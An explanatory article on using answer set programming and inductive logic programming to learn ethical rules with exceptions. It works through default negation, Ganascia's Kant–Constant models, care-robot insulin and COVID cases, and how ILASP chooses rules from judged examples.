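# Learning ethical rules with exceptions through answer set programming

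## How an answer set program states a rule with exceptions

In answer set programming (ASP), a person writes knowledge as logical rules, and a program called a solver computes the sets of facts that those rules support, known as answer sets. The approach grew out of the programming language Prolog and logics for reasoning with incomplete information, and its uses range from spacecraft design to historical linguistics, as Lifschitz recounts in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*. Researchers in machine ethics, which tries to build machines that can work out which action is ethically best, adopted ASP because its rules can hold in general but allow exceptions. Many moral rules work this way. Lying is wrong, for example, but few people would condemn a lie that saves a life.

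People can write such rules by hand, or a machine learning system can learn them from cases that people have judged. The learner searches for a logic program that reproduces those judgments. If a later case contradicts a learned rule, the learner can add an exception and keep the rest. How this works depends on the logic, especially on what can be inferred in an ASP program when information is missing.

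### Facts, rules and negation as failure

The smallest statement in a program is an atom, such as `lie(a)`, which applies the predicate `lie` to an object `a`, here some particular act. A rule joins atoms:

```
wrong(A) :- lie(A).
```

The part of the rule to the left of `:-` is the head, and the part to the right is the body. The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma in the body means "and". `A` is a variable because it begins with a capital letter, so the rule stands for every rule made by replacing `A` with a named act. A fact, such as `lie(a).`, is a rule with no body, so it holds unconditionally.

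A constraint is a rule with no head. The constraint `:- lie(A).` rejects every solution that contains a lie. It allows no exceptions, so a program that contains both this constraint and the fact `lie(a).` has no solution. A modeller can use a constraint to absolutely prohibit an agent from choosing something, but a rule with exceptions needs something else.

That something is negation as failure, which ASP writes as `not`. The condition `not p` holds when the program cannot derive `p`. With it, the rule about lying becomes:

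```
wrong(A) :- lie(A), not saves_life(A).
```

This is a default rule. A lie is wrong unless something shows that it saves a life. Lifschitz traces the reading back to Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980, where a default has the form "if F is believed, and G can be consistently believed, then believe H". Here F is that the act is a lie, G is that it does not save a life, and H is that it is wrong. (Programmers also write exceptions with separate "abnormality" predicates or by ranking rules, but the negated condition is the plainest form.)

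The order of the rules in an answer set program does not affect its answer sets, so a learner can add a rule anywhere in the program. In Prolog, the order can affect whether a query finishes, as Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009) show in *Answer Set Programming*, an introductory text.

### Computing an answer set by hand

Negation as failure has a circularity in it. Whether `not p` holds depends on what the rules can derive, and what they can derive depends on which `not` conditions hold. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1988), in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, broke the circle by guessing first and checking afterwards. Take a program P and a set M of atoms, where M is a guess at everything that is true. Two deletions turn P into a simpler program, the reduct of P with respect to M:

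1. Delete every rule whose body contains `not p` for some `p` in M.
2. Delete all the `not` conditions from the rules that remain.

The reduct contains no negation, so it has exactly one smallest model. Starting with the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears produces this model. The guess M is an answer set of P if it equals the smallest model.

Here is the calculation for a program of two rules, one of them a fact. Only one act is in question, so the variable can go:

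```
lie.
wrong :- lie, not saves_life.
```

The program has three atoms, which makes eight possible guesses. They fall into two groups.

If the guess leaves out `saves_life`, the `not` condition disappears and the reduct is `lie.` together with `wrong :- lie.`, whose smallest model is {lie, wrong}. Of the four guesses in this group, only {lie, wrong} matches it.

If the guess includes `saves_life`, the rule about wrongness is removed. The reduct is then just `lie.`, and its smallest model is {lie}. That model does not contain `saves_life`, so it matches none of the four guesses that do. The program has one answer set, {lie, wrong}.

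One of the failed guesses, {lie, saves_life}, does satisfy both rules in the ordinary logical sense, because the lie is not wrong and there is an excuse. It fails because no fact or rule supports the excuse. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, returns to Gelfond and Lifschitz's own explanation that answer sets are "possible sets of beliefs that a rational agent might hold" when the agent has only the program to go on. Such an agent does not believe there is an excuse when it has no grounds for one.

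A program may have several answer sets or none. The pair `truth :- not lie.` and `lie :- not truth.` has two, {truth} and {lie}, and neither is preferred. The single rule `p :- not p.` has none, because if a candidate set leaves out `p`, the reduct derives it, and if the set includes `p`, the reduct is empty and cannot derive it. Eiter and colleagues point out that adding this rule, with a new atom `p`, to any program leaves it with no answer sets, so a learner that adds rules freely can make a program unusable. In 1988 Gelfond and Lifschitz treated programs with several answer sets, or none, as outside their semantics. Since 1999, by Lierler's account, practitioners have read each answer set as a separate solution to a problem. One can then ask what holds in every answer set (cautious reasoning) or in at least one (brave reasoning).

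### Adding a fact and losing a verdict

Suppose it now emerges that the lie saved somebody. The program gains one fact:

```
lie.
saves_life.
wrong :- lie, not saves_life.
```

If the guess leaves out `saves_life`, the fact puts it back into the smallest model, so the guess fails. If the guess includes it, the rule about wrongness drops out, and the smallest model is {lie, saves_life}, which is now the only answer set. The program no longer concludes `wrong`, although nobody deleted or edited a rule. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because adding premises can remove conclusions.

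Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If every lie is wrong and this is a lie, then this is wrong, whatever other premises are added. Adding the judgment that this lie was not wrong makes the theory inconsistent, and every statement then follows from it, including that every act is wrong and that no act is. The only remedy is to change the general rule. *Toward Common Sense Ethic for Discreet Agents* makes the same point about a moral code with a general duty to tell the truth and a more specific rule that suspends it for certain hearers. Taken as plain rules, the two contradict each other because the general one applies in every case.

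Writing the exception into a classical rule keeps the rule consistent but makes it too weak to use. Suppose an act is wrong if it is a lie and does not save a life. Someone who knows only that an act is a lie cannot use this rule to conclude that it is wrong without first proving that it does not save a life. With twenty exceptions, they would need twenty such proofs.

In classical logic, "if an act is a lie and does not save a life, it is wrong" is equivalent to "if an act is a lie and is not wrong, it saves a life". The corresponding ASP rules behave differently. Given only the fact `lie.`, the rule `wrong :- lie, not saves_life.` yields `wrong`, while `saves_life :- lie, not wrong.` yields `saves_life`. Lifschitz demonstrates this difference with abstract letters. In ethics, the choice of head determines what an agent assumes when it knows nothing more, so a learner has to get a rule's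 direction right as well as its content.

Contradictions can still leave an ASP program with no answer set. For example, the unqualified rule `wrong :- lie.`, the fact `lie.` and the constraint `:- wrong.` together have none. The rest of the method is about finding the exception the rule needs.

### Unknown and false

In the last example, `wrong` is missing from the answer set, which is weaker than a finding that the lie was permissible. A program with only negation as failure cannot distinguish "we know this is false" from "we have no information". Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, described this as an important limitation and added a second negation, `¬p`, which solvers accept as `-p`. According to lecture slides from TU Dresden, `-p` holds when it is in the answer set, and `not p` holds when `p` is absent from it. An atom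 can thus be true, explicitly false, or neither.

Consider a hospital system that decides whether to share a patient's record for research:

```
share :- not objects.
share :- -objects.
```

The rule with `not` implements opt-out consent, since the system shares the record whenever no objection is on file, even if nobody asked the patient. Replacing `not` with `-` changes this to opt-in consent, so the system shares the record only if the file states that the patient does not object.

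The same choice arises for lying. With `not saves_life` in the body, a lie is wrong until someone establishes that it saves a life. If the body contains `-saves_life` instead, the program gives no verdict until someone has ruled that out. Only the version with `not` is a default. It counts missing information against the liar, so the reliability of its verdicts depends on how thoroughly people looked for excuses.

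### Why researchers treat ethical rules as defaults

Papers in the field often justify ASP in one sentence by saying that ethical rules are default rules, which tolerate exceptions. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, call this common understanding, but Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, treats it as one position among several. Some philosophers accept it, while particularists doubt that morality rests on general principles at all, and Kant held that the duty of truthfulness has no exceptions. Ganascia aimed to write rival positions as ASP programs and use a solver to work out what each implies.

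The test case is a dispute between Kant and the French writer Benjamin Constant over whether you may lie to a murderer who asks where your friend is, when the friend is hiding in your house. Ganascia wrote three models by hand, without machine learning, and ran them on the solver smodels.

The model of Aristotelian ethics picks an action that solves the problem and is `not unjust`, where justice depends on how bad the action's worst consequence is. The program states values as defaults: lying is worse than anything that the program does not rank below it, and so is murder. These defaults make lying worse than murder and murder worse than lying, so the two tie. In half of the answer sets the speaker tells the truth and the friend dies, and in the other half the speaker lies. Adding the fact that a lie is better than a murder removes all the answer sets in which the speaker tells the truth.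 Ganascia objects that nothing inside the system justifies this fact, so a person has to supply it.

To model Kant's ethics, Ganascia replaced the value ordering with a rule that everyone adopts whatever maxim "I" adopt. Someone whose maxim is to lie cannot be trusted, and the model requires that at least one person can be trusted. If I grant myself a right to lie, everybody has it, trust disappears and the model excludes the maxim. So I must tell the murderer the truth. Ganascia also tried a version in which one other person, Peter, lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder. The only effect is that Peter loses my trust. The model can therefore represent people who lie while still excluding lying as a maxim for oneself.

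Constant's objection was that there are many principles, some more specific than others, and that the most specific one should govern. We owe the truth in general, but not to someone who does not deserve it. In simplified form, Ganascia's rules are:

```
tell_truth :- not undeserving.
tell_lie   :- undeserving.
```

The hearer counts as undeserving if the worst consequence of the truth is worse than a lie. With this rule, every answer set contains the lie. Ganascia correctly stresses that nobody had to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend, but the condition for `undeserving` still uses the ordering of bad things, so the value judgment is now part of the exception.

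Constant's model is the one that later learning work resembles. It has a general rule with a negated condition, and a second rule that defines when the condition applies. In the Kantian model, the predicate for telling something takes a speaker and a content. Constant's exception concerns the hearer, so Ganascia could not state it without giving the predicate an extra place for the hearer.

A second philosophical source is W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who argued that we have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Each one binds us unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Dyoub and colleagues report that, on this view, any theory built on a single principle is bound to fail. A prima facie duty resembles a default rule, but for Ross an overridden duty keeps some force. If I break a promise to help an accident victim, I still owe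 something to the person I let down. A blocked rule in ASP has no remaining force. Ross also offered no general ranking of the duties and left the weighing to judgment in each case, whereas a program needs an explicit condition for when a rule gives way.

### Learning such rules from judged cases

Ganascia could write the exceptions down because philosophers had argued over this one example for two centuries. Most applications have no such literature. In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) wanted a customer-service chatbot to follow its company's code of conduct. They found that such codes consist of words like honesty, empathy and confidentiality, with no rules connecting them to an actual reply. They thought experts could not write those rules for every situation in advance, so they proposed learning them from cases.

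The method is inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules. An ILP task has these parts:

- background knowledge B, a logic program with what the learner may take for granted;
- positive examples E⁺, statements that should follow;
- negative examples E⁻, statements that should not follow.

The learner looks for a hypothesis H, a set of rules such that B and H together entail every positive example and no negative one:

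B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The survey *Turning 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020) gives a less strict version, in which H should entail as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. This leaves room for mistaken judgments. An ASP program can have several answer sets, so a definition for ASP also has to specify which of them an example must hold in. ILASP, a family of learners made for ASP, therefore has its own definition of the task.

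Suppose B contains `lie(a).`, `lie(b).` and `saves_life(b).` A judge condemns the first lie and excuses the second, so `wrong(a)` is a positive example and `wrong(b)` a negative one. The hypothesis `wrong(A) :- lie(A).` fails because it derives both `wrong(a)` and `wrong(b)`. Adding `not saves_life(A)` to the body fixes this. The bare fact `wrong(a).` also fits both examples but doesn't apply to any other lie, so fitting the examples does not by itself identify a good rule.

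Part of the remedy is to limit what the learner may write. Mode declarations list the predicates that it may use in heads and in bodies. For the two lies they could look like this, though the notation varies between systems:

```
modeh(1, wrong(+act))
modeb(1, lie(+act))
modeb(1, not saves_life(+act))
```

`modeh` describes a permitted head and `modeb` a permitted condition. The number, called the recall, limits how often the learner may use the pattern. The sign `+` marks a place for an input variable, `-` a place for an output variable, and `#` a place for a constant. No line here allows a constant, so the learner cannot memorise `wrong(a).` Without the last line, the learner could not find a solution, because any rule it could still write that classified the first lie as wrong would also classify the second as wrong.

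For their chatbot, Dyoub and colleagues used the learner ILED, which revises its rules as cases arrive. The only permitted head was `unethical(V)`, where V is a reply to a customer. The permitted conditions were that the reply lacks supporting evidence, spreads a false belief, or exploits emotions. There are eight possible bodies if a rule may use or omit each condition, and 27 if it may also put `not` in front of each. The evidence condition is an ordinary predicate, although its name, `not_supportEvidence`, begins with "not". The trainer supplies it as a fact about the reply, so in the terms used above it is closer to explicit falsehood than to negation as failure.

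Much of ILP's appeal for machine ethics comes from this small hypothesis space. Judged moral cases are scarce because a person has to think about each one, and statistical methods usually need many examples. According to Cropper and colleagues, ILP systems can generalise from few examples, often from a single one, because the background knowledge rules out most hypotheses. The learned rules are also readable, so an ethicist can disagree with one and change it. Dyoub and colleagues suggest using a rule's conditions to explain why the chatbot avoided a reply. Their own evidence for these benefits is slight, because they ran only a preliminary experiment on a small set of examples and left tests in real conversations for future work.

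Learning from few examples also has a drawback, because the designer must use B and the mode declarations to supply whatever the cases do not. Cropper and colleagues note that ILP is often criticized for relying on hand-made background knowledge. In ethics, this means that the designer decides which exceptions are possible before the learner has seen any case. The chatbot's declarations, for example, do not describe the customer. If a reply were harmless to most people but cruel to someone recovering from an eating disorder, ILED could not learn that exception from any number of judged cases.

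## Turning judged cases into examples a learner can use

People tell moral cases as stories, but a learner needs each case as facts written in chosen predicates, with a verdict attached. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (2026), a guide to a faster but less general relative of ILASP, lists what a user must write before learning starts: background knowledge, mode declarations, examples, and a scoring function that ranks the hypotheses. For ethical rules, the user must decide who judges the cases, which facts to record about each one, which predicates the rules may use, and what the verdict should be when a relevant fact is unknown. The last decision is easy to make by accident, because it can be implicit in a predicate's name.

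### Taking a resident's insulin

In *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022) imagine a robot called Hal that runs errands in a care home where many residents are diabetic. Carla, a resident, tells Hal that another resident, Dave, has insulin, and asks Hal to take some for her. The situation is new to Hal, so it consults Robin, a human "ethical teacher". Robin asks whether Hal knows if Dave is diabetic, because losing the insulin would harm him if he is.

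The study turned this exchange into six annotated cases:

| Resident | Time | Recorded facts | Verdict on taking the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | has insulin | unethical |
| p1 | 5 | has insulin, not diabetic | not unethical |
| p2 | 2 | has insulin, not diabetic | not unethical |
| p2 | 7 | has insulin | unethical |
| p4 | 3 | has insulin, not diabetic | not unethical |
| p5 | 4 | has insulin | unethical |

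There were three mode declarations, in which `$` marks a place for a constant (here the name of the action):

```
modeh unethical($actionName, +person, +time)
modeb notdiabetic(+person, +time)
modeb not notdiabetic(+person, +time)
```

The learner was XHAIL, which takes all the cases at once. With the spelling tidied, it returned this rule:

```
unethical(takeInsulinFrom, V1, V2) :-
    not notdiabetic(V1, V2), person(V1), time(V2).
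```

Taking insulin from a resident is wrong unless the record shows that the resident is not diabetic. The "not" in `notdiabetic` is only part of the name, as it is in `not_supportEvidence` in the chatbot study.

XHAIL had only three possible rule bodies to choose from, because a rule in this vocabulary can omit `notdiabetic`, require it or negate it. Omitting it forbids all six takings, and requiring it forbids exactly the three that the teacher allowed. Only the negated version fits the teacher's verdicts, and two cases, one with each verdict, would have been enough to identify it.

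As with the chatbot, the vocabulary limits which exceptions Hal can learn. No predicate represents whether Carla might die without the insulin, or whether Dave had offered her a spare dose. The rule also does not prohibit taking insulin from a non-diabetic resident without asking, because no predicate represents consent.

### When nobody knows whether Dave is diabetic

None of the six cases records that a resident is diabetic. The three condemned cases just lack any information on the point, so what XHAIL learned from them is how to treat ignorance. The opposite rule would be:

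```
unethical(takeInsulinFrom, V1, V2) :-
    diabetic(V1, V2), person(V1), time(V2).
```

The two rules agree whenever the record settles the matter, and disagree when it is silent:

| What the record shows about Dave | Rule with `not notdiabetic` | Rule with `diabetic` |
|---|---|---|
| Dave is diabetic | unethical | unethical |
| Dave is not diabetic | no objection | no objection |
| nothing | unethical | no objection |

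The way the designer records the cases determines which of these rules a learner can find. Suppose the designer offers only the predicate `diabetic`. A resident known not to be diabetic and a resident of unknown status then have identical records, but the teacher allows taking insulin from the first and condemns taking it from the second, so no hypothesis fits both verdicts. The designer might try to fix this by assuming that the three condemned cases involved diabetics and adding `diabetic` to each. The learner would then learn the opposite rule from the same six verdicts, and Hal would take insulin from anyone whose medical status it had never checked.

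Caution seems right here, because taking a diabetic's insulin can kill and checking takes a minute. But if Carla is in danger and nobody can find out about Dave in time, the cautious rule still forbids Hal to act.

In the story Hal does something that neither rule describes, which is to ask. With the explicit negation `-p`, a program can state when to do that:

```
ask(P, T) :- person(P), time(T),
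             not diabetic(P, T), not -diabetic(P, T).
```

The rule applies only when the record lacks the relevant information. For a system to learn it, a designer would have to allow `ask` as a rule head and collect cases in which asking was right. In the care-robot study, the story includes consulting Robin, but no learned rule covers it.

### Going out with COVID-19

In the second story, Dave wants Hal's help to leave his room and get a coffee at the bar during the pandemic. Robin asks whether Dave has tested positive. Again there are six annotated cases:

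| Resident | Time | Recorded facts | Verdict on going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | goes out | not unethical |
| p1 | 2 | positive, goes out | unethical |
| p1 | 3 | goes out | not unethical |
| p2 | 4 | goes out | not unethical |
| p2 | 5 | positive | not unethical |
| p2 | 6 | positive, goes out | unethical |

The mode declarations permit `goout` and `positiveCovid` as conditions, each with or without `not`, which makes nine possible bodies. XHAIL learned:

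```
unethical(goout, V1, V2) :-
    positiveCovid(V1, V2), goout(V1, V2), person(V1), time(V2).
```

(The published rule has `positive` in place of `positiveCovid`. This looks like a slip, but a solver would treat the two names as unrelated, so the rule would never apply.) Of the nine bodies, only this one fits. `goout` alone fails because some outings involve no positive test, and `positiveCovid` alone fails because p2 is positive at time 5 but stays in.

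In this example, an untested resident may go out, so the action is permitted when information is missing. The paper uses the opposite default in its other example and doesn't compare the two. Each is defensible. Confining everyone who lacks a test result, for example, would be harsh. But Hal could not have learned the cautious version anyway, because the vocabulary has no predicate for a negative test.

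Dyoub and colleagues then imagine that another resident, Sara, asks for help to get to the gym. Hal recalls that she tested positive two days earlier, without symptoms, and refuses. The learned rule alone does not support this refusal, because it requires a positive result at the same time as the outing, and the background knowledge lists only times, residents and actions. Supporting it would require a further rule that a positive result continues to apply until something ends it. That rule would conflict with the case at time 3, in which p1 goes out blamelessly straight after a positive result, unless the record also showed that p1 had recovered.

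### Verdicts from experts, customers and the public

Hal's rules can be no better than Robin's judgment. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues propose showing the public vignettes in which values conflict, collecting their opinions, and using machine learning to extract the principles behind them. Disagreement grows with the number of judges, and two people may give opposite verdicts on identical facts. No hypothesis can then satisfy the strict definition of an ILP task, so a designer has to settle the disagreement first or use a learner that tolerates unexplained examples.

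Conversations are another source of cases. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2022), in *Learning Domain Ethical Principles from Interactions with Users*, combine ASP and ILP to learn a domain's ethical principles from conversations between users and a dialogue system. They argue from practical philosophy that AI systems could acquire ethical judgment through experience. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, had already built a prototype of such learning that monitors customer-service chats and uses ILED to learn. As in the group's 2019 study, a person supplied the verdicts.

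In their example a customer asks about the features of a product, and the reply is that ProductX is environmentally friendly. The claim has no bearing on this product, and the company's code treats irrelevant slogans of this kind as manipulation. One program extracts the reply, another translates it into `environmentally_friendly(productX)`, and a third looks for a verdict. Its background knowledge lists the phrase as a sensitive slogan, and it has the learned rule:

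```
unethical(V1) :- sensitiveSlogan(V1), not relevant(V1), answer(V1).
```

The program has no information about whether the slogan is relevant, so it classifies the reply as unethical. Adding the fact that the slogan is relevant removes that classification. The burden of proof is therefore on the seller, as it was on Hal in the insulin case.

Before this rule existed, the monitor could not reach a verdict, which triggered learning. A human expert then labelled the reply as ethical or unethical and supplied the background knowledge, mode declarations and examples for ILED. When the slogan is relevant, the program no longer derives `unethical`, but the published rule doesn't derive `ethical` either. Unless another rule does, the monitor again has no verdict and will call the expert about a harmless reply.

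The evidence from this prototype is limited. In *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS*, a longer account of the same system, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues report tests on a small set of similar examples. They attribute this to a lack of data and describe a web application where people could contribute real or invented encounters with customer service.

Members of the group have since proposed a more general, modular framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience (Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Towards practical ethics for AI*, also reviews two decades of machine ethics and illustrates the framework with two medical case studies. They suggest that moral norms could emerge from reasoning about particular situations and evolve over time. The vocabulary used to describe cases would then have to evolve too, because a learner cannot derive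 a norm about consent from records that never mention consent.

### From sentences to facts

In the care-robot study, people wrote the facts by hand. This is slow, but the person writing them can notice when a story leaves something out. The customer-service monitor used a small Prolog parser that could handle only simple sentences and a small part of the vocabulary of customer service.

Language models can handle far more varied wording. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM2LAS, a system that learns to answer questions about short stories, using a language model for translation and ILASP for learning. Given a few worked examples, the language model, Llama-3.3 70B, turns each sentence into an atom, so "Sam moved to the bathroom" becomes `go_to(sam,bathroom)`. The system adds a time based on the sentence's position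 in the story. A solver then tries to answer the question, and if its answer is wrong, ILASP receives the story and the correct answer as a new example.

An example for ILASP has three parts: atoms that must be in the answer set, atoms that must be absent from it, and a context, which is a small program that applies to that example only. A hypothesis H accepts the example if at least one answer set of B ∪ H ∪ context meets both conditions. Two of the insulin verdicts could look like this:

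```
#pos({unethical(dave)}, {}, {person(dave).}).
#pos({}, {unethical(dave)}, {person(dave). notdiabetic(dave).}).
```

The first example requires the verdict `unethical` when the record does not include whether Dave is diabetic, and the second forbids that verdict when he is known not to be. Because each case has its own facts, the designer does not need time numbers to keep the cases apart.

The phrase "at least one answer set" matters when a story leaves something open, such as whether John is in the park or the garden. When an answer must hold in every answer set, LLM2LAS gives ILASP a negative example that rules out any answer set without that answer. A designer of moral examples could use negative examples in the same way to distinguish permissible acts, which appear in some answer sets, from required acts, which appear in all of them.

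LLM2LAS also supplies the rule that Sara's test result needed. Part of its background knowledge is:

```
holdsAt(F,T+1) :- holdsAt(F,T), not terminatedAt(F,T), time(T).
```

Under a default rule about time, a state that holds now will also hold at the next moment unless something ends it. ILASP has to learn what starts and ends each state.

The system also writes its own mode declarations, which the customer-service group had left for future work. The concept in the question becomes a permitted head, and the statements in the story supply permitted conditions. Whoever writes the translation prompt still influences the vocabulary, because the published prompt begins with a list of available predicate names.

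Borroto and colleagues tested LLM2LAS on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, with 1,000 training examples per task. It solved 15 tasks with 100% accuracy and no human help. Two more needed intervention. It reached 100% on the counting task after the researchers added a rule for counting, and 97.8% on the spatial positions task after they reformulated that task to avoid recursive rules. Three tasks remained unsolved.

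Older systems scored at least as well. By the same account, a 2016 system by Mitra and Baral, which combined a parser with a modified version of XHAIL, reached 99.68% on bAbI, and a 2023 system with hand-written ASP rules scored 100% on all 17 tasks that LLM2LAS solved. LLM2LAS saves labour, since the 2016 system needed hand-written mode declarations and the 2023 one needed hand-written rules.

In this experiment, the language model translated all 20 tasks correctly. The failures came from the learning step, where there were too many possible rules or the task depended on notions not stated in the stories. But bAbI is an easy test of translation, since each task has only four characters, six locations and three objects, and involves no dispute about what counts as harm. Unstated notions are more worrying for ethics. Carla does not mention in her request that Dave might need his insulin, so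 a faithful translation would leave that out.

### What translation can change

Negation is where a translator can most easily alter a moral rule. Take the sentence "Hal may take insulin from a resident who is not diabetic." It has two natural translations:

```
may_take(P) :- person(P), not diabetic(P).
may_take(P) :- person(P), -diabetic(P).
```

With the first, Hal may take Dave's insulin if it knows nothing about him. The second requires a record that he is not diabetic. The English wording can be the same for both, so the translator has to choose. *PrologMCP* (2026) describes a Prolog interface for language models that makes this choice in advance. Its prompt instructs the model to write every negation in a rule body as negation as failure, which treats whatever the program cannot prove as false. This is reasonable for logic puzzles, where the text contains everything relevant, but in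 a care home it would produce the first, reckless version of the rule.

A translator can avoid the ambiguity with exact but stilted English that few nurses would use. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025), a benchmark study, words `-p` as "p is explicitly false" and `not p` as "there is no evidence that p". In this style, the condition in XHAIL's insulin rule becomes "there is no evidence that Dave being diabetic is explicitly false".

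Rules containing "unless" involve the same choice. *Not What You Meant* (2026) examines whether language models follow a specified reading of negation, and it includes a prompt with the instruction to encode "P unless Q" as a rule for P with the condition `not q`. Under that instruction, "taking insulin is wrong unless the resident is not diabetic" gives the cautious rule, which forbids taking insulin when the resident's status is unknown, while "taking insulin is fine unless the resident is diabetic" permits it. Many people would think the two sentences mean the same thing. A designer can catch the difference by deleting the fact about diabetes from a case, running the program again, and asking the judge whether the new verdict is acceptable.

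Inconsistent names also cause problems. If a model writes `positive` in one place and `positiveCovid` in another, an ordinary solver treats them as unrelated. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024) uses a language model to translate moral principles and facts into Prolog, and matches predicates by how similar their text is. This would probably link the two COVID predicates, but it might also link `diabetic` and `notdiabetic`, which have opposite meanings.

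### Drafting rules with a language model

A language model can also propose the rules themselves. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) describes a prototype in which a person and a language model draft ethical rules for a robot together. The user describes a planning problem and names broad principles, such as beneficence or privacy. The model proposes specific rules with a reason for each, and the user can add, remove or change them. The user then rates the importance of each rule's ethical features from 1 to 5, and the model turns the rules into code that attaches costs to actions. Finally, a planner produces one plan with the rules and one without, so the user can compare them.

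No learner takes part, and the person reviews proposed rules, whereas Robin judged cases. The proposed rules can include considerations that a designer would have missed. In one of the paper's examples, an unauthorised shortcut may be justified if a passenger needs urgent medical care but not on a leisure trip. If the designer of a learning task had not thought of medical emergencies, the mode declarations would contain no predicate for them. But people may find it harder to spot a bad rule in the abstract than a bad verdict on a particular case, and a missing exception is harder still to notice.

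In an earlier evaluation of the method with the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the generated rules had a similarity score of 0.82, and code generation had a success rate of 82.2%. Zhong and colleagues call these results promising but not exceptional. The similarity score comes from Sentence-BERT, a statistical comparison of sentence meanings that can rate two rules as close even when one has a misplaced negation. The user therefore has to check both the rules and the code. To do this in the prototype, the user needs some knowledge of planning languages, which its designers acknowledge most intended users are unlikely to have.

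## How a learner finds a rule and its exceptions

Many rules can fit the same judged cases, so a learner needs a way to choose among them. ILASP returns the shortest set of rules that fits every case. Each exception makes a rule longer, so ILASP includes one only when a judged case requires it.

### The task that ILASP solves

Law (2021), in *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming*, defines the task formally. It has background knowledge B, a hypothesis space S, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. The space S contains every rule that the mode declarations permit, and a hypothesis H is any subset of S. As in the insulin examples, each example e has inclusions (required atoms), exclusions (forbidden atoms) and a context. The program B ∪ H accepts e if

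some answer set A of B ∪ H ∪ context(e) satisfies inclusions(e) ⊆ A and exclusions(e) ∩ A = ∅.

A hypothesis H covers a positive example if B ∪ H accepts it, and a negative example if B ∪ H does not. A single fitting answer set is therefore enough to cover a positive example or violate a negative one.

The difference matters when a program leaves a choice open. Suppose the care-home robot Hal can either take Dave's insulin or ask first:

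```
take :- not ask.
ask  :- not take.
```

This program has two answer sets, one for each action. A designer could add three examples:

```
#pos({take}, {}, {spare.}).
#pos({ask}, {}, {refused.}).
#neg({take}, {}, {refused.}).
```

The learner is given three examples. If Dave has a spare dose, taking it must be one of Hal's options. If Dave has refused, asking must be an option, and taking must not be. The constraint `:- take, refused.` fits all three examples. Without the example that requires asking to be an option, the shorter constraint `:- refused.` would also fit. It rules out taking when Dave refuses, but it does so by leaving the program with no answer set, so Hal has no permitted action.

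XHAIL and ILED cannot learn such constraints. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, class both as brave learners, which only require the examples to hold in at least one answer set. Law, Russo and Broda (2018) explain the limitation in *The Complexity and Generality of Learning Answer Set Programs*. A constraint only removes answer sets, so any answer set that fits the examples with the constraint also fits them without it, and the examples never require a brave learner to add a constraint. Brave learners therefore cannot learn absolute prohibitions on what an agent may choose. The limitation does not affect default rules such as those in the care-robot study, where each program has a single answer set.

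ILASP measures a hypothesis by its length |H|, the number of literals (atoms, with or without `not` in front) in its rules, including their heads. For example, `wrong :- share.` has length 2. A designer can give an example a penalty, which lets ILASP leave that example uncovered and incur the penalty instead. Without penalties, ILASP has to cover every example, and the best hypothesis is the shortest that does so.

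Law proves that, given a finite task and enough time and memory, ILASP finds a hypothesis of lowest cost if any solution exists and otherwise reports that there is none. This guarantee is strong by the standards of the field, but it covers only cost. Several hypotheses may tie for the lowest cost, and the shortest rule that fits five cases may give the wrong verdict on a sixth.

### Four cases about sharing a record

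Suppose a hospital wants a rule about when it is wrong for an employee to share a patient's record. The possible facts are that the employee shares the record, that the patient has consented, and that there is an emergency. A judge has decided four cases:

| Case | Facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | not wrong |
| 1 | `share` | wrong |
| 2 | `share`, `consent` | not wrong |
| 3 | `share`, `emergency` | not wrong |

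In ILASP's notation, with no background knowledge, the task is:

```
#modeh(wrong).
#modeb(share).
#modeb(consent).
#modeb(emergency).

#pos(c0, {}, {wrong}, {}).
#pos(c1, {wrong}, {}, {share.}).
#pos(c2, {}, {wrong}, {share. consent.}).
#pos(c3, {}, {wrong}, {share. emergency.}).
```

The acquittals are positive examples with `wrong` among the exclusions. Writing them as negative examples would let ILASP fit case 2 with the constraint `:- consent.`, which gives the program no answer set whenever a patient consents. With positive examples, each case must have an answer set, so adding a constraint can never help ILASP fit it.

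*An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* notes that ILASP automatically allows the negated form of each body condition, so `not consent` needs no declaration. As with the chatbot's three conditions, this gives 3³ = 27 possible rules, here with the head `wrong`. Any combination of these rules is a hypothesis, so even this small task has 2²⁷ hypotheses, or about 134 million.

With case 0 alone, the shortest solution is the empty hypothesis, under which nothing is wrong. Case 1 requires a rule. The one-literal fact `wrong.` would make case 0 wrong as well, so the shortest solution has two literals:

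```
wrong :- share.
```

This rule already condemns sharing with the patient's consent, although the judge has not yet considered that. A short rule has few conditions and so tends to apply widely. Case 2 then contradicts it, and the shortest solution grows to three literals:

```
wrong :- share, not consent.
```

Case 3 contradicts this rule in turn, because the patient in an emergency has not consented. The new solution has four literals:

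```
wrong :- share, not consent, not emergency.
```

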